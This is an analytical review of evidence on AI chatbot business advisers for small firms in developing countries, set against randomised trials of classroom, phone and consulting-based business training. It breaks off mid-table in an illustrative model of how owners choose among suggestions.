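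A trial on a Chinese platform tested training for new sellers. Marsheck reports that an AI tool used current performance data to choose training materials for each seller, and that these sellers earned higher revenues than sellers who were not offered training. This appears to be the experiment in Jin and Sun's *Lifting Growth Barriers for New Firms* (2021). That experiment offered practical lessons on running an online shop and, according to a World Bank blog post, reached more than two million new sellers between May 2019 and June 2020. The Inter-American Development Bank lists the effect on monthly revenue as about 3% (0.03 in logarithms, with a standard error of 0.01).

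The Chinese result is precise because the sample was very large, but it measures the effect of training. The control group got no lessons, so the comparison cannot separate the value of the AI's choices from the value of the lessons. The AI, which predated ChatGPT by years, also chose from material people had prepared and could not generate its own suggestions. And because all the sellers were new to the platform, researchers had little track record to use in sorting them into low and high performers.

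Courses that teach owners to use AI are closer to the Kenyan trial, because owners may then ask a chatbot for advice. Marsheck reports that profits grew at small and mid-sized Czech businesses, compared with similar firms, after training in AI for marketing, finance and other work, but gives no figure. This seems to be the trial that Pereira-Lopez (2025) registered in *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs*. It invited 112 firms to workshops with practice in ChatGPT and the design program Canva, and offered 56 others no programme.

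With 168 firms and a single follow-up survey, the Czech trial's 95% interval would extend about 0.32 s.d. either side of the estimate. The trial could therefore detect a large average gain, but it would probably miss a loss of 0.09 s.d., the Kenyan estimate for low performers, in one half of its sample. The firms had also volunteered for help with AI, and instructors showed them where to use it. A positive result would suggest that this kind of course helps, but it would not show what happens when an owner gets a chatbot and a short introduction.

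In *AI Business Applications Training and Business Outcomes*, Drydakis (2025) studied a four-month course for 121 entrepreneurs in Britain who were immigrants, disabled or not heterosexual. The course covered AI tools for tasks such as accounting and customer communication. Drydakis surveyed the entrepreneurs before the course in 2023 and again a year later. By then, their digital skills had improved and were more strongly associated with revenue growth.

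The study had no comparison group, and many owners took up AI from 2023 to 2024 without any course. Drydakis mostly calls the results associations but also claims "clear evidence" that the training improves business performance, which is too strong a claim for this design. The results are also averages for the whole group, and owners who face discrimination may still have been running successful businesses.

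Some evidence from outside trials suggests that stronger firms gain more. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a study of more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the United States published by the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that adopting AI raises labour productivity in European firms by 4%, with the largest gains in medium and large firms. But large firms differ from high performers among the self-employed, and the study measures AI use in general rather than advice to owners.

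### Four registered trials

More direct evidence may come from four trials in the AEA RCT Registry, a public database where economists post plans for their trials. None of the four entries includes results. The Chilean trial was due to finish on 1 October 2026, so its results may appear first if they are not already out.

| Country | Participants | What the groups receive | Income measures | Planned end |
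|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | about 900 microentrepreneurs | online course on using AI, or no course until the final survey | revenue and profit | 1 October 2026 |
| Tanzania | 3,000 current and aspiring owners | voice AI assistant, recorded lessons, both or neither | weekly income, as an exploratory outcome | 31 December 2026 |
| Indonesia | 600 informal firms | AI assistant, business software, both or neither | sales and profit, as secondary outcomes | 31 July 2027 |
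| Uganda | 332 entrepreneurs in Kampala | customised AI mentor, or no mentor | sales and profit | 31 December 2027 |

The Ugandan trial most closely repeats the Kenyan one. Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, plans to give half of the entrepreneurs a year's access to a chatbot designed to help them understand customers and increase demand. The trial will survey owners several times about their business practices as well as their income, which should help show what they changed.

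Its main weakness is that it has only about half as many owners as the Kenyan trial. Its confidence intervals will therefore be roughly 1.4 times as wide if incomes vary as much and owners are surveyed as often. A loss among low performers as large as the Kenyan one would then be only slightly more likely than not to reach statistical significance. The researchers balanced the two groups on gender, type of business and an index that includes earlier AI use and mentoring. The entry does not mention a planned comparison of low and high performers, so Anderson's team may report only an average.

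The Tanzanian trial reaches people without WhatsApp. According to the AEA RCT Registry, some participants can phone an AI assistant for free five times a month for six months and ask it questions in Kiswahili. Others get recorded lessons about credit and mobile payments. This allows a direct comparison between open-ended answers and a fixed course, which the Kenyan trial could not offer because its control group barely used the business guides.

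But the main outcomes are borrowing, financial knowledge and confidence in solving business problems. The researchers expect the assistant to have its largest effect on confidence, but an owner can become more confident while making worse decisions. They treat weekly income as exploratory because the period is short, and plan to analyse it with the inverse hyperbolic sine, the transformation that gave so much weight to zeros in Kenya. About 300 people per group should complete the final survey, enough to detect an effect of 0.23 standard deviations but not one of 0.09.

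A 2026 entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, describes a trial that compares four groups of 150 firms. The main outcomes are whether firms use digital tools and whether they register with the government. Firms that get a tool also get messages comparing them with others in their industry, which the researchers hope will correct overconfidence. A difference between the AI group and the control group could therefore come from the messages. Comparing the AI group with the group that gets only business software would help isolate the AI's effect, since both groups receive the messages. The registry entry still has placeholders where it should state the smallest effect the trial can detect.

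Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025), in *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, are testing a short course in Chile that teaches record-keeping, marketing, stock control and financial planning through examples that use AI. They will measure revenue and profit about six months after the course begins. The course combines AI with ordinary business training, so a gain could come from either. The trial will be more useful for deciding whether to offer such a course than for finding out whether unaided owners can tell good AI advice from bad.

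### Services that report messages and surveys

Organisations have meanwhile given thousands of people access to AI advisers. The International Labour Organization (ILO) is piloting SABY, a WhatsApp adviser, alongside its business training. *Africa's Informal Businesses Need an AI Dividend They Can Count* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites ILO figures showing that 838 entrepreneurs had used SABY and exchanged more than 64,000 messages by July 2026. MAIA, whose software runs SABY, has a much larger service of its own in Latin America. MAIA's *Results* page lists 13,640 people reached and just over a million messages by June 2026.

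These figures show that people are willing to use the services, but not whether the advice is good. SABY's figures work out to about 76 messages per entrepreneur. An owner might send that many because the advice keeps helping, or because the last suggestion failed and she needs another. The Kenyan adviser would have looked successful by this standard, because most owners who were offered it used it.

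MAIA also asks its users about sales. The 239 respondents reported an average gain of about $11 a month, but 56% reported no increase, 31% reported a gain of up to about $40, and 13% reported more. These three answers cover all respondents and do not include a fall in sales, so the survey cannot detect the kind of harm that the Kenyan trial found. An owner whose sales dropped by a tenth would presumably be counted under "no increase", along with owners whose sales stayed the same.

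The people who answered are also unlikely to be typical. MAIA sends the questions after two to ten months of use, so an owner who tried a bad suggestion and gave up in the first week never sees them. MAIA warns about this, and about users who give favourable answers to be polite. It also points out that the figures are for revenue, not profit, which matters because a price cut can raise revenue and lower profit.

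The ILO commissioned a separate evaluation of MAIA among coffee farmers in Colombia. Among 102 farmers surveyed twice, the share with formally registered businesses rose from 2% to 17%, and 55% said they had directly carried out MAIA's recommendations. The surveys were two months apart, according to Klinger (2026) in *Impact Numbers*. The rise in registration is large for such a short time, and MAIA may well have contributed. But the same farmers' use of formal financial services fell from 63% to 44%. If the rise in registration counts as a benefit of MAIA, the fall in use of financial services should count as a harm. The surveys had no comparison group, so they cannot show whether MAIA caused either change. The share of farmers who carried out the recommendations does not show whether MAIA helped them, because following bad advice can do harm.

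GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty, has tried a chatbot in rural Rwanda with people much poorer than most of the Kenyan owners. Its *The robots work at night* (2026) reports that 832 people who each received about $1,000 sent 21,169 messages, voice notes and other inputs in six months. They asked about sick children and marriage as well as business, including "What business has quick profits?" The charity found that the chatbot handled Kinyarwanda and voice notes unreliably and had less information about villages than about the capital.

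One recipient said that her farm's profits had risen from $5 to $30 a week. She had also put $300 into the farm, so it is unclear how much of the increase, if any, came from the chatbot rather than the cash. The charity GiveDirectly confirms in the comments on its *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* that the profit figure is self-reported and that it is not yet collecting detailed economic data.

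Both organisations are running experiments, but so far mainly to compare versions of their chatbots. MAIA is comparing coaching designs, and GiveDirectly is comparing prompts. Such tests can show which version is better, but not whether either leaves owners worse off than having no chatbot. GiveDirectly plans to follow them with a comparison of cash alone and cash plus a chatbot, and says it will not expand the service unless economic outcomes improve. That comparison could reveal harm as well as benefit if GiveDirectly also reports the results separately for recipients who were doing worse at the start.

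## What decades of business-training trials found, and for whom

Economists began running randomised trials of business training for small firms in the early 2000s. Classroom courses raise profit on average, but few trials had enough participants to show whether weaker business owners lost money, as they did with the AI adviser in Kenya.

### The average effect of a classroom course

A typical course has one trainer, 15 to 40 owners and 3 to 12 days of lessons on subjects such as record-keeping, pricing, marketing and stock control. *Small business training to improve management practices in developing countries* (McKenzie, 2021) pooled the trials of such courses in a meta-analysis, a weighted average that gives more weight to more precise studies. In the World Bank's *Reassessing the evidence for "business training doesn't work"*, McKenzie reports average gains of 4.7% in sales (95% confidence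 interval 0.2% to 9.2%) and 10.1% in profit (4.1% to 16.1%).

McKenzie and colleagues updated these averages in November 2025, to 4.7% for sales and 10.7% for profit. Three newly added studies lowered them from 5.6% and 12.1% in the previous edition of the review. The averages have changed so little since 2021 that the older intervals are still a fair guide to the uncertainty.

An increase of a tenth is large for a course that often lasts five days. A year of schooling raises earnings by 7.6% in the average developing country, and five days is about a thirtieth of a school year. At that rate, the course would add about a quarter of one per cent, and even a course 20 times as effective as school would add only 5%. The World Bank post also compares training with investment. The $177 that an average course costs would bring in $7 to $9 a month if invested in a small business at a very high return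 of 4–5% a month.

The gain is limited because most owners change few of their practices. A course may cover 20 or 30, but McKenzie and colleagues report that the average participant improves only one or two.

Ordinary programmes may do worse than these averages, since researchers often pick the best providers and supervise them closely. Most trials also don't measure losses among untrained competitors. A trial with 3,537 women in Kenya did, by randomising training across whole markets. Three years later, the trained women's profits were 15.4% higher (3.4% to 27.3%) and total sales in their markets had grown, so they had not simply taken customers from their neighbours.

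### Why single trials often found nothing

When McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff reviewed 13 randomised trials in 2013, only one had found a statistically significant effect on profit and only two on sales. Most of the trials were too small to detect an effect of the size that training probably has, but many readers concluded that training does not work.

If profits vary as much as in the earlier example, a trial with a single survey would need about 3,100 owners to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10% gain (0.1 standard deviations). It would need about 12,500 to have the same chance of detecting a 5% gain. Many trials had a few hundred owners, and few had more than 3,000.

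Many early trials also followed owners for less than a year, and some lost touch with a large share of them. Even the large trials did not always measure profit. One that did not was in Peru, where researchers offered some of the 4,500 clients of a microfinance lender up to 22 weekly lessons. They found better business practices and no clear change in revenue.

### From simple rules to hired consultants

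Researchers have tried several ways of improving on the standard course, including teaching less. In the Dominican Republic, they compared the two-drawer course described earlier with conventional accounting lessons and with no training. The estimate of the two-drawer course's effect on sales was too imprecise to be useful, partly because sales figures were missing for almost half of the firms. A trial of 2,408 owners in Ecuador gives stronger evidence. After a year, a four-hour course in simple rules about money had raised daily profits by 8.1%, with an interval from 0.7% to 16.0%.

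Personal-initiative training tries to change owners' attitudes, encouraging them to look for opportunities, learn from mistakes and make their business different from others. In Togo, researchers divided 1,500 owners into three groups, which got this training, a traditional course or nothing. Both courses had 36 hours of classes, followed by four monthly visits from a trainer. Over the next two and a half years, personal-initiative training raised profit by 30% (15% to 44%), compared with 11% for the traditional course. It cost $750 per person, which the average owner earned back in less than a year.

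Later trials of similar courses have had weaker results. One in Ethiopia found a gain of 1.2%, with an interval from a loss of 11% to a gain of 13%. The pooled gain in profit from this kind of training is 14%, with an interval that just includes zero. The Togolese result may be partly due to good trainers or to the visits after the course, which not all the other programmes had.

Mentoring matches a business owner with a more successful one. In a trial with 372 women in Kenya, researchers recruited mentors from the more profitable businesses and paid them $10 each. The pairs met weekly for a month, and many carried on for more than a year. Profits rose by 20% at first, while classroom training had no significant effect. The gain had disappeared about a year after the mentoring began. Another Kenyan trial added mentoring to a classroom course at a cost of $553 per firm and found no benefit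 beyond that of the course.

Consultants work with an owner on the problems of that firm, but most of the evidence comes from businesses much larger than a market stall. A trial in Mexico tested weekly four-hour sessions over a year, with 432 firms that had an average of 14 workers. The advice cost $12,000 per firm, of which the firm paid 10–30%. Five years later, the firms with consultants employed 57% more people than those without, although the employment records covered just over half of the sample. The effects on profit at the end of the year were positive but not robust.

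Researchers in Colombia tested whether firms could share a consultant, in a trial with 159 makers of car parts. Advising firms in groups of three to eight cost $10,000 per firm and improved management as much as individual advice, which cost $30,000. Sales rose by about 30% over three years with group advice. A follow-up eight to ten years after the start found smaller and less reliable gains from individual advice than from group advice, so the grouped firms may have learned as much from each other as from the consultant.

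An owner can also get someone else to do the work. A trial in Nigeria, with firms of two to 15 workers, compared training and consulting with subsidies for hiring a skilled worker or paying an outside provider. Consulting cost $4,000 for 88 hours and improved business practices two years later, but its estimated effects on sales and profit were too imprecise to interpret. Firms that had received a subsidy to hire help were more likely to go back and pay for more with their own money, which is better evidence that they found it useful than a favourable survey answer. An owner who makes $100 a month could not afford such help, but an AI that writes her advertisement does a small part of the same work.

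### Lessons by text message and telephone

Phone lessons are the older technology most like an AI adviser, because they reach owners cheaply and without a teacher. *Short Messages Fall Short for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Mehmood, 2024) tested a text-message course in a trial with 4,700 owners in Kenya. A random 2,820 were offered about 150 short messages on marketing, pricing, records and stock, which they could work through by replying to a simple chatbot. The other 1,880 got messages that reminded them about their business but taught them nothing.

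After three months, owners who had the course knew more about good business practice (by 0.20 standard deviations) and used more of it (by 0.33). Their sales were 12% higher and their profits 15% higher, but these estimates were imprecise. The gains were larger and statistically significant among younger owners. After twelve months, all these effects had disappeared. *Text-message business training helped Kenyan entrepreneurs briefly, but gains faded* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the latest version of the paper, dated 2 November 2026, reaches the same conclusion.

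The early gains are less certain than the finding of no gains at twelve months. Mehmood surveyed about 300 owners at three months and 2,780 at twelve, so the chance error was about three times as large in the early survey. The result for younger owners comes from roughly 150 people. Some of the apparent fading could be due to an overestimate of the early gains. But use of the course collapsed within five months as owners stopped replying, so a lasting effect would be surprising.

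*SMS Training and Micro-Entrepreneurship Performance*, on a trial with Kenyan shopkeepers, is more favourable to automated text lessons. But the trial tested the timing of a lesson more than its value, because it compared shopkeepers who got the lesson during the December 2020 holidays with others who had got it in November.

Telephone lessons have done no better. In *Heuristics on Call*, Cole, Joshi and Schoar (2024) tested recorded advice with business owners in India and the Philippines. The owners got one message a week for 21 or 22 weeks, on keeping business cash separate, giving customers credit, managing stock and dealing with suppliers (Cole 2022). Business practices improved by 0.06 to 0.12 standard deviations, but the researchers found no effect on sales or profit. In estimates that McKenzie and colleagues give from an earlier draft, profit changed by −0.2% in India (−6.8% to 6.4%)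 and by −4.1% in the Philippines (−13.5% to 5.3%). These ranges rule out neither a useful gain nor a harmful loss.

Live teachers keep owners' attention, but moving their classes online saves little money. In a trial with more than 2,200 women in Mexico and Guatemala, small Zoom classes cost $50 per person, compared with $62 in person. Sales rose by 23% in the first two months, but the gain was close to zero by six months. In Ethiopia, 22% of women finished a course on an app, compared with 71% for the same course in a classroom.

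Some longer courses have had lasting effects. In Uganda, young people took an intensive three-week course near the end of secondary school. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Entrepreneurs* that nine years later, the participants' businesses earned 16% more profit and 20% more revenue than those of the comparison group.

### The tailors of Accra

The best-known case of small firms taking expert advice and gaining nothing comes from Ghana. In *Consulting and Capital Experiments with Microenterprise Tailors in Ghana*, Karlan, Knight and Udry (2014) worked with 160 tailors and seamstresses in Accra who had at most five employees and apprentices. They randomly offered each one a year of free advice from the international consulting firm Ernst & Young, a cash grant of about $133, both, or neither.

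Four consultants visited the tailors' shops one to four times a month, for up to an hour each time. They started with record-keeping, then moved on to the profit on each garment, customer service and plans for the individual shop. The average tailor got a total of ten hours of advice, far less than the researchers had planned, because many tailors were reluctant to make time for it.

The tailors followed the advice for a while. Before the trial, only 17% kept written records. After about six months, 63% of those with a consultant did, but a year after the consultants left, the share had fallen to 28%. By then, the advised tailors ran their businesses no differently from the others.

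Tailors who had a consultant also earned no more than the control group. About six months after the visits began, they reported making 26 cedis ($17) a month less. A few months later they reported making more, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and after that there was no difference. Over all the follow-up surveys, advice alone raised monthly income by 0.9 cedis, compared with a control-group average of 146. The interval around that estimate runs from a loss of about 28% to a gain of about the same size.

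The early loss is weak evidence of harm. It appeared in one of several surveys, and when surveyors visited every tailor every other day the following month, they found no difference in revenue or expenses. McKenzie and colleagues write that the advice lowered short-term profits and that the tailors dropped it as a result, which is a more definite conclusion than the data support.

Karlan and colleagues similarly think the tailors tried the new practices, learned that they were not profitable and went back to their old ones. But a single tailor would have trouble learning this when researchers with 160 tailors could not measure the effect precisely. Keeping records is also tedious, and the consultants often struggled to convince tailors that it was worth doing. Some tailors may have stopped because nobody was coming to check.

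Two of the tailors, whom the researchers call Sarah and Jess, got both advice and cash, but Sarah's profit grew much more. She already kept records and owned two good sewing machines. She began making clothes to sell from her shop without waiting for orders, and her monthly profit rose from 90 cedis to 333 in two years. Jess worked from a kiosk and was looking after her sick mother. She tried keeping records but gave up. Her profit rose from 30 cedis to 80, a smaller gain than the control group's average of 109 cedis.

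*Consulting and Capital Experiments with Microenterprise Tailors in Ghana*, J-PAL's summary of the trial, suggests that advice such as sewing clothes before finding a buyer may have been profitable for talented tailors but lost money for less skilled ones. This is plausible, since unsold clothes tie up cash that a poor tailor needs. But Sarah started out better placed than Jess and might have outperformed her without any help. An earlier paper on the trial, *Hoping to Win, Expected to Lose* (Karlan, Knight and Udry, 2012), notes that some tailors did well but that the sample was too small to establish a pattern. The idea that the advice affected strong and weak tailors differently is therefore still a hypothesis, whereas the Kenyan researchers tested theirs.

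The tailors who had consultants still liked them, and said they would pay about $4 an hour on average to continue, a large sum for someone making roughly $100 a month. The researchers suspect that the tailors felt personal loyalty or hoped a polite answer would bring more free help. Either way, the tailors' satisfaction was a poor guide to how the advice had affected their income, and the same may be true of owners who praise a chatbot.

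The Ghanaian trial also lasted much longer than the Kenyan one. Most tailors with a consultant were still keeping records after six months, while the Kenyan trial ended about two months after owners got the AI adviser. If owners eventually abandon bad advice from a chatbot, the Kenyan trial was too short to show it.

### Who gains more from human advice

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the samples and results of traditional training trials vary so much that they offer little guidance on who benefits most. Trials that compared groups had conflicting results.

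Owners with less schooling seem to do relatively well with simple rules. In the Dominican Republic, they gained more from the simplified course than from accounting lessons. In Ecuador, the simplified course worked especially well for women and for owners who scored low on cognitive tests. A trial in Mozambique gave owners only figures comparing their sales with those of similar firms. Low performers responded by working longer hours, and their sales and profits rose over the next year.

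Individual advice may favour stronger firms. A trial in Peru with 1,098 women-owned businesses, averaging three workers each, tested 24 hours of consulting, given either individually or in groups of six or seven. Both versions raised sales by roughly a third and profit by about a quarter. Firms that were larger, better run and better connected at the start gained more from individual consulting. The researchers found no substantial differences of this kind with group consulting, perhaps because weaker owners could learn from the others. Group consulting also cost about half as much, at $686 per firm.

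The Peruvian result is the closest parallel to the AI trial in Kenya, because in both cases an adviser responded to each owner's circumstances and the stronger firms did better. But the Peruvian researchers used machine learning to search for differences between firms after the trial, and the review does not report that weaker firms lost money, which would be much more worrying than smaller gains.

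The evidence on gender is just as mixed. Seven and a half years after the personal-initiative course in Togo, men who had taken it earned $148 a month more than men in the control group. For women, the difference was $39 and not statistically significant. The researchers could not fully explain this, but they suspect that the trades where women mostly work have less room to grow.

*The Effectiveness of Management Training Programs* (Busso, Park and Irazoque, 2023) pooled 431 estimates from 44 studies in rich and poor countries. Programmes only for women raised profit but did not clearly improve management, productivity or survival, while mixed programmes improved all three. This compares different programmes, so it does not show whether women gain less than men in the same class.

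These results suggest that weaker owners do best when someone else has already chosen what matters and simplified it, which is a reason to try simple rules in an AI tool. But the evidence is thin, because most trials were too small to compare groups reliably and researchers who find a difference are more likely to mention it than those who find none.

### How the AI adviser compares

The table compares the Kenyan AI trial with the main results for human advice and recorded lessons. The AI figures combine revenue and profit and are shares of the whole sample's average, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

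| Advice | Time after it began or ended | Effect on profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom courses, pooled | varies | +10% | 4% to 16% |
| Personal initiative, Togo | up to 2.5 years | +30% | 15% to 44% |
| Simple rules, Ecuador | 1 year | +8% | 1% to 16% |
| Telephone lessons, India | 3 months | 0% | −7% to 6% |
| AI adviser, Kenya, all owners | about 2 months | about +4% | −5% to 14% |
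| AI adviser, Kenya, low performers | about 2 months | about −8% | −13% to −3% |

Only the estimate for low performers is clearly negative in the table. Its interval looks too narrow beside the others, because both the loss and the interval would be much larger if measured as a share of low performers' own income.

AI advice is much cheaper than classroom training. In Kenya, classroom training costs between $125 and $900 per person, according to Mehmood, while a year or so of AI advice costs perhaps $5. To recover a training cost of $177 within a year, an owner has to earn nearly $15 more a month, compared with about 40 cents more to recover the cost of AI advice. Text messages are cheaper still, at about 9 cents for each extra course the provider supplied in Mehmood's trial.

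Classroom training can become cheaper too. An organisation in Uganda taught the staff of local charities to give its course, and the owners they trained did about as well at 55% of the cost. Training people to use AI may also be worth the money. In early results from the Czech trial described above, monthly profits rose by around €500, which would cover the cost of the course in a month. However, those firms had an average of 10 to 12 workers, and they had an instructor.

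An AI adviser can be so cheap that even a tiny benefit would justify its price, but no realistic trial could detect a benefit that small. A trial would need around 1.8 million owners to reliably detect a gain of 40 cents on a monthly profit of $100, which is about 0.004 s.d. The low price makes it tempting to offer the adviser without much evidence, but it leaves out the money owners lose by following bad advice. An owner who loses $10 a month for two months has lost four times what the provider spent on her.

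### Is harm to weaker owners new?

Earlier training programmes could have harmed weaker owners without anyone noticing, because a pooled gain of 10% can include a loss among weaker owners and a larger gain among stronger ones.

A single trial must be very large to detect a difference between the effects on low and high performers. With equal-sized groups and a single survey, it needs about 12,500 owners to detect a difference of 0.1 s.d., four times as many as it needs to detect an average effect of that size. The Kenyan AI trial detected a difference with far fewer owners because it surveyed them several times and the difference was unusually large, at 0.27 s.d.

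Human trainers may also do less damage than AI advice. The simplified courses in Ecuador and the Dominican Republic helped the less educated, and a trainer who teaches a fixed set of proven practices is unlikely to propose something ruinous. A consultant can also spot problems on site, such as a tailor's kiosk with no padlock. But in the Ghanaian trial, months of personal attention from professionals left small firms no better off, and the trial was too small to show which firms ended up worse off.

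The Kenyan trial is the clearest evidence so far that business advice can make weaker owners poorer, but it does not show that only AI advice does so. Researchers could check whether classroom courses had the same effect by pooling data from past trials and splitting each sample at its median starting profit. The trials for which McKenzie and colleagues compare effects on employment cover more than 20,000 firms, and many of the original teams recorded profits before the training began.

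## What the AI suggests and how owners choose

Otis and colleagues kept every message that owners in the Kenyan trial exchanged with the AI adviser, and asked everyone in the trial to describe what they had changed in their businesses. They conclude from these texts that low and high performers got much the same advice but acted on different parts of it. The texts are fairly good evidence that the advice was similar, but much weaker evidence that poor choices caused the loss of income.

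### From a question to a list of suggestions

Otis and colleagues spent several months on the adviser's system prompt and asked Kenyan owners whether the answers were clear, relevant and practical. The prompt told GPT-4 to learn about the business, including its type and location, before offering three to five strategies. In the two conversations the researchers published in full, GPT-4 almost always offered strategies without asking about the business first. It asked for details in one of its 24 replies, but listed five strategies in the same message.

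So owners had to supply the facts. The introduction to the adviser included instructions to do this, with the example of a sugarcane farmer who mentions the county, the size of the plot and a drought. The average question was about 14 words.

In one published conversation, a high performer who ran a fast-food joint next to a minibus terminus wanted to get ahead of several similar places nearby. GPT-4 suggested unusual dishes, better service, a loyalty programme, community events and cleanliness. Its messages included no questions about what a meal cost to make, who the customers were or what competitors charged. The owner typed 3 to hear more about loyalty programmes and got five versions, each giving customers a discount, free food or another reward.

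The owner then raised the problems that GPT-4 had not asked about. New dishes would cost more to cook, low-income customers might not pay higher prices, and community events would cost money. GPT-4 suggested cheaper versions, such as dishes made from affordable local ingredients and paper punch cards. Later the owner reported fair returns from a new special meal and asked whether to replace the whole menu. GPT-4 sensibly advised adding dishes one at a time and tracking their sales.

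The other conversation was with a low performer who sold milk. After his supplier raised the price, he raised his own and lost some customers. He picked "flexible pricing" from GPT-4's first list, and its next list included a free litre with every ten, credit for regular customers, and "buy one get one free". GPT-4 had not asked what he now paid for milk. Selling two litres for the price of one would lose money on every sale unless he paid less than half the retail price.

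He also asked what else he could sell and chose dairy products from the list. He then reported that he could not find a reliable supplier and that customers did not like the new products. When he later wrote that yoghurt had not worked, GPT-4's reply gave five more ideas but included no question about why it had failed. The ideas included making cheese and running workshops on dairy foods, with homemade yoghurt as an example.

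The fast-food owner argued with the suggestions, while six of the milk seller's ten messages were just a number. Across the whole trial, though, low performers typed only slightly more numbers than high performers.

### How similar the questions and answers were

Low and high performers used the adviser in much the same way:

| Per user | Low performers | High performers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent, average | 18.7 | 15.5 |
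| Messages sent, median | 9 | 8 |
| Numbers typed for more detail, average | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Words per question, average | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Suggestions received, average | 22.3 | 26.7 |
| Suggestions received, median | 15 | 15 |

Users received about two dozen suggestions on average, but the median in each group was 15. A few heavy users, including one who received 365 suggestions, raise the average.

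To compare what the owners asked about, two people read all 4,810 messages and picked out 1,450 business questions clear enough to classify. GPT-4 then sorted these into ten topics. About a fifth asked for new business ideas, and finance and farming came next. Low and high performers asked the adviser about similar topics and got answers on similar topics.

Comparing broad topics could miss finer differences, so the researchers turned each owner's messages into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then trained a program to predict from these numbers whether an owner was a low or a high performer. In the 2024 working paper, Otis and colleagues report that the program was right 49.2% of the time when it used the questions and 48.2% when it used the answers. Both figures are below the 51.8% it would have scored by always guessing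 the larger group. For the published version, they changed the procedure to test the program on 100 random splits of the data, and they came to the same conclusion.

The test could have missed a modest difference, since the 95% interval for the questions runs from 42% to 58%. It also compares only the text, and nobody graded how well the suggestions suited each firm. The same advice to start a loyalty programme, for example, may pay off for a restaurant with many regular customers but lose money for a kiosk that mostly serves people passing through.

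### What owners reported changing

In the last three surveys, owners could describe any new products, services and ways of working, and the change that had most affected their business. They wrote about 50 words on average. Owners with the adviser were no more likely than the control group to describe a change, so the adviser seems to have affected which changes owners made more than whether they made any.

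The best evidence that the AI adviser had any influence on owners comes from another guessing test in the 2024 working paper. A program used each owner's description of their changes to guess whether that owner had the adviser. It was right 61.7% of the time, while always guessing the larger group would have been right 50.5% of the time. Because the researchers had assigned the adviser at random, it probably caused the difference, at least in how owners described their changes.

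The researchers also found that, after adjusting for the words in the owner's questions, a word was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in an owner's description if the adviser had used it with that owner. This is less convincing because the calculation apparently does not adjust for how common each word is. A word like "customers" would often appear in both texts even if nobody followed the advice.

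Otis and colleagues then searched the descriptions for keywords. The figures for owners with the adviser in this table add the estimated effect to the control group's average:

| Share of owners who mentioned | Low performers, control | Low performers, AI | High performers, control | High performers, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 1% | 2% | 1% | 11% |
| Discounts or advertising | 41% | 53% | 55% | 50% |

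High performers with the adviser also used about 21% more uncommon words, such as "peanut" and "headphones", than high performers without it. The researchers take this as a sign of more specific changes. They found no such effect among low performers, though the difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance.

The examples fit this pattern. According to the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, a car-wash owner introduced a popular detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers, and an internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories. Low performers who had the AI adviser wrote about discounts on purchases above 1,000 shillings, free delivery and painting the shop to advertise it.

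But only about 17 high performers with the adviser (11%) mentioned it. Higher sales may also have made owners more inclined to give it credit.

### Whether discounts and advertising explain the loss

The researchers' explanation is that low performers chose generic advice, which cut their margins or raised their costs without bringing in enough customers. *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the trial, sums this up as "Judgment Decides Value". The explanation is plausible, but one result in the table fits it poorly. Without the adviser, high performers mentioned discounts or advertising more often than low performers did (55% compared with 41%). Low performers with the adviser reached 53%, so in this respect the adviser made them more like the successful owners.

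Discounting and advertising therefore cannot be bad for every business. The researchers published five examples of the tailored changes that high performers made with the adviser, and three mention price cuts, discounts or free delivery. One poultry farmer lowered some prices slightly, but also bought better chicks and sold them for 250 to 300 shillings instead of 150. Perhaps low performers chose discounts that did not suit their shops, carried them out badly, or could not afford to wait for the benefits.

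The additional owners who mentioned discounts or advertising are also too few to explain the whole average loss of about 1,600 shillings a month. They made up 12 in every 100 owners, so each would have had to lose about 13,000 shillings a month, nearly the entire profit of the median owner in the trial. Some owners who would have offered discounts anyway may have offered bigger ones, and others must have lost money through changes that the keywords do not pick up.

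The keyword search is crude. It counted any description containing "free", "discount", "reduc", "offer" or "adver" as discounting or advertising. That would include a low performer in the control group who wrote about reducing debts and a high performer with the adviser who wrote about reducing inconvenience to clients. Such errors affect every group, so they probably hide differences between groups more than they create them. The search also doesn't separate small discounts from ruinous ones, or price cuts from advertising.

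The 12-point increase could also be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 22 points. The researchers searched for keywords about discounts and advertising after noticing both in the same descriptions, so the search is not an independent test of the idea. They turned to this exploratory analysis after seven planned survey measures, including management practices and innovation, showed no consistent pattern.

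The researchers' survey data may already allow a better test. Owners reported whether they had advertised or attracted customers with a special offer in the past three months. The researchers counted both as good management and combined them with 14 other practices in an index. Separate results for these two practices would show whether low performers did more of either.

### A simple model of choosing

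A small model shows how the same list of suggestions could help one owner and hurt another. Otis and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a diagram that has discounts on the losing side and gaming accessories on the winning side. The numbers below are also illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

Suppose the effects of the adviser's suggestions on an owner's income follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The owner reads n suggestions and carries out the one that looks best to her. Her discernment, r, is the correlation between how good the suggestions look to her and their actual effect on her income. If r is 1, she ranks them perfectly, and if r is 0, her choice is no better than a random one.

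Let z be how good a suggestion looks to her, on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The suggestion's true effect is

m + r × s × z + e

where e is the part she cannot see, which is zero on average however good the suggestion looks. Since she picks the suggestion with the highest z, the expected effect of her choice is

m + r × s × E[max of n standard normals]

The last term is the average of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.95 for 24 draws and 1.16 for five.

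Now let the average suggestion lower income by 4% (m = −4%), with a standard deviation of 6%. About a quarter of the suggestions would then raise income. The results depend heavily on discernment:

| Discernment (r) | Best-looking of 24 | Best-looking of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0% | −4.0% |
| 0.1 | −2.8% | −3.3% |
| 0.34 | 0% | −1.6% |
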